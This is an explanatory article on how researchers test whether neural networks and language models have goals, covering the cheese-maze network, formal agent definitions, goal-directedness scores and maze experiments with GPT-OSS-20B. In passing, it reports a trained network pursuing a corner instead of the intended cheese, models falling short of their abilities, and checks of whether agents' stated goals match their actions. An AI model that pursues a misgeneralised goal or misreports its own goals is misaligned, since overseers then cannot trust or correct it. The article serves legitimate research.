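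This network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Using three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, Mini and colleagues could predict the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps, as if cheese that looked close influenced the network more. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which it pursues, but a single rule for weighing cheese against corner would also fit the same routes.

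The network turns a picture of the maze into one set of numbers after another. About halfway through, there are 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 in all. In 11 of these grids, the high values appeared where the cheese was. The researchers tested what these grids do in two ways:

1. They replaced the 11 grids with those from another maze. If the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of cases. If it was in a different place, the move changed in 40 per cent. So the grids mainly carry the cheese's position, along with a little other information.
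2. They set a single number in one of the grids to 5.5. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The second edit worked only partly, and was less effective for places far from the usual path to the top right corner. Editing all 11 grids helped slightly, raising the typical probability of each correct step from about 65 to 70 per cent in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

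Mini and colleagues describe the grids as representations of a goal, but the edits may instead have changed what the network perceived. When the researchers subtracted the difference that cheese normally makes to the numbers, the network often behaved as if it saw no cheese. Hiding a mouse from a cat also stops the cat from chasing it, but doesn't change the cat's appetite. Adding the same difference might have been expected to increase the network's "appetite", but it had no effect on how often the network went for the cheese.

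The experiment still gives much better evidence than a detector that only reads information from a network, because it shows that the network uses these numbers to choose its route.

### Agent or device?

Looking inside a network doesn't settle when we should say it has a goal. Three groups have proposed formal answers, all influenced by Dennett's intentional stance.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting the same movements. A device description lists how a system responds to each immediate situation, while an agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take a shortest route to it. Their example is a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The calculation goes like this:

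1. The device rules use only what is in front of the triangle and its last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and about 280 trillion possible rules.
2. The agent descriptions use four goals, one for each balloon, and allow for different rates of mistakes.
3. The two families of descriptions start with equal odds. Bayes' rule then shifts the odds towards the family that gave the observed moves the higher probability.

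| Movement | Better description | How many times more probable it makes the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 900 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | Almost 100,000 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The clumsy journey gives stronger evidence of the goal than the direct one because it was longer and the balloon was harder to reach. This method can therefore recognise a goal in a system that pursues it badly.

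But whether the calculation classes a path as an agent's or a device's depends on which goals are on the list. One path headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation classed it as an agent's path if goals were allowed to change midway, and as a device's if they weren't. It classed a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. The triangle's goal could be described as avoiding walls, but that goal was not among the four on the list.

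Langosco and colleagues used this method on a small maze, with every open square as a possible goal. It assigned a 99.99 per cent probability that a path leading to where the goal used to be came from an agent. The probability was only 7 per cent for a system that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation combines a test like this with a requirement that reward be low, although *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never specify how low.

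### Would it act differently if the world did?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. It criticises methods that consider only what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to block a pipe. The rock blocks the pipe perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Psychologists use a similar test when they change what an animal's action does.

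Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75 per cent of the time. The two chances swap, and left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns about the new ice and switches is an agent by this definition, while one that keeps choosing right is not.

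The same approach can separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse's position matters to it only because of the cheese, so if getting the cheese no longer depended on its position, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

The thermostat connected to an air conditioner fails this test, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. For the same reason, they generally don't count a trained network whose parameters no longer change. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, because the designers would have built it differently for an air conditioner. They also count the network together with its training process.

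This helps to explain the cheese experiment. Training adapts to wherever the reward is, so retraining with the cheese in varied places produces a network that finds it. The finished network, trained on the old mazes, keeps going to the corner. For some purposes, though, it seems too strict to say that this network is not an agent. Knowing that it goes to the corner lets people predict its route through mazes new to both the network and its designers, which is useful to anyone affected by its behaviour.

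A language model is a harder case. Its parameters are usually fixed during use, but it can read the results of its earlier actions and change its plan. GPT-6 Astra did this when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that some small models instead tend to repeat a command they have just seen fail. This tendency weakened as models grew larger in every family tested, but the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

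### A score for each possible goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. They don't require the system to pursue the goal perfectly. Their method considers imaginary agents at every level of competence and uses the one whose choices best match the system's. For a single choice, the score is

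average of ln(probability that the imaginary agent gives to the choice made) − ln(1/number of options)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a three-square corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best match is an imaginary agent that also does so 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability this agent gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing between the two directions gives ln ½, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the score for the goal "get the cheese". A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

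These numbers measure the evidence for the goal over guessing. After ten trials, an average of 0.19 favours the goal by about 7 to 1, and an average of 0.69 by 1,024 to 1.

The example can be extended to the problem of the corner by treating the right-hand end as a second possible goal:

| What the mouse does | Where the cheese is | Score for cheese | Score for right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
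| Always goes right | Left or right, equally often | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | Left or right, equally often | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | Left or right, equally often | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | Left or right, equally often | 0.69 | 0 |

The first row is the training maze, where the goals get equal scores. Moving the cheese makes their scores differ. In the last row, a mouse that avoids cheese gets the top score for the cheese goal, which looks wrong. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because never getting the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always getting it. They note that such a system could be given a negative score instead.

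The choice of candidate goals matters even more here than in the balloon example. If we count a system's own actions as a possible goal, every system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score, because its actions always match that goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the candidates don't include the real goal, the score may be misleadingly low, so they treat a low score only as a lack of evidence for a goal.

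A system that cannot change its behaviour can also score well. The mouse that always goes right would get 0.69 even if a jammed leg stopped it from turning left. Kenton and colleagues' test would reveal the problem if the tester changed what going right does, but the tester would need control over the mouse's world, and the mouse would need some way to learn of the change.

Third, the score mixes motivation with ability. The 80 per cent mouse might want the cheese as much as the perfect one but have a poor sense of smell. An easy task can also lower the score. In a test on a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues made a program take more and more random steps, and its score fell towards zero. But a perfect program's score also fell when they enlarged the target area, because a larger target is easier to reach.

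### Do more capable language models try harder?

To separate trying from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's result with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. Suppose that random choices give 15 centimetres on average and that a model measures well enough to reach 18. If it averages 17, it has gained 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model that is worse at measuring and could reach only 16 scores 1 if it averages 16.

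Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. They gave eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI four tasks with three to five blocks, and ran each task and each part 30 times. Most models scored below the maximum. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once and built a poor tower.

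Goal-directedness did not rise clearly with capability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do. They did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

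This evidence comes from only eight models and dates from March and April 2025. The team left out models that reason at length before answering, because those they tried often made up the environment's replies. The leading models of late 2026 do reason at length. They succeed at long games without instructions, which shows that they can keep working towards a goal, but game scores, unlike Everitt and colleagues' measure, don't separate effort from ability.

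The measure also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to be brief may stop taking measurements early because brevity competes with accuracy, much as an animal saves energy. It would then look unmotivated even though it was serving the goal of brevity quite well.

### What the words reveal

Language models can describe their goals, so one might read their plans. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined plans from 946 turns of the board game Risk, in which players conquer territories. The final goal appeared in 58.5 per cent of Gemini's plans, 3.1 per cent of Claude's, 1.4 per cent of Kimi's and 0.4 per cent of GPT-5.1's. Gemini's share rose to 100 per cent when it held at least 20 territories.

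Players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns with such language and 4.1 on other turns. This doesn't show that mentioning the goal helped, because Gemini wrote most of these plans and did so more often when it was already ahead, and a player with more territories may find it easier to take others. A model can also pursue a goal that it never mentions, just as people walk home without saying that they are going there.

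*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) warns against treating goal-like text as evidence of goals, because language models learn from text by people, who write about their goals all the time. In an experiment described in *Technical Report* (2025), researchers switched the goal of AI agents that managed investments, for example between making profits and reducing emissions. They later asked the agents what their goal was and could check the answers against what each agent had done.

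### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internal representations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download, text maps of mazes between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares. The model chose one step at a time. Its choices got worse in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no detectable difference, though it probably would have if the model had been following a habit such as "prefer right".

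The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues' network also collected useless keys, but its training reward had encouraged this. Arghal and colleagues' model was given its goal in the instructions, and its tendency to pick up keys probably came from text it had been trained on long before.

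A wrong move might still serve the goal if the model represented the maze inaccurately, and a score based only on the real maze would miss this. The team therefore trained a detector to reconstruct a map from the model's internal numbers. The map got about 70 per cent of the squares right. It blurred the walls but placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since there are only four directions and often more than one is right. Even so, the result suggests that many mistakes came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

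*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that behavioural tests depend on what researchers assume about goals, and that tests of a network's internals depend on how researchers interpret its numbers. Both kinds of test also rely on researchers being able to list the possible goals in advance. Arghal and colleagues' detector, for example, could only sort squares into types that they had chosen, such as wall, open or goal.

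One way to check an interpretation is to change the numbers inside the network and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. Arghal and colleagues replaced numbers with those from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place. This affected the model's choices only when they changed every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing just one layer where the detector had read the map had no effect. GPT-OSS-20B evidently holds a rough map of the maze, but nobody has yet shown that it uses that map to choose its steps.
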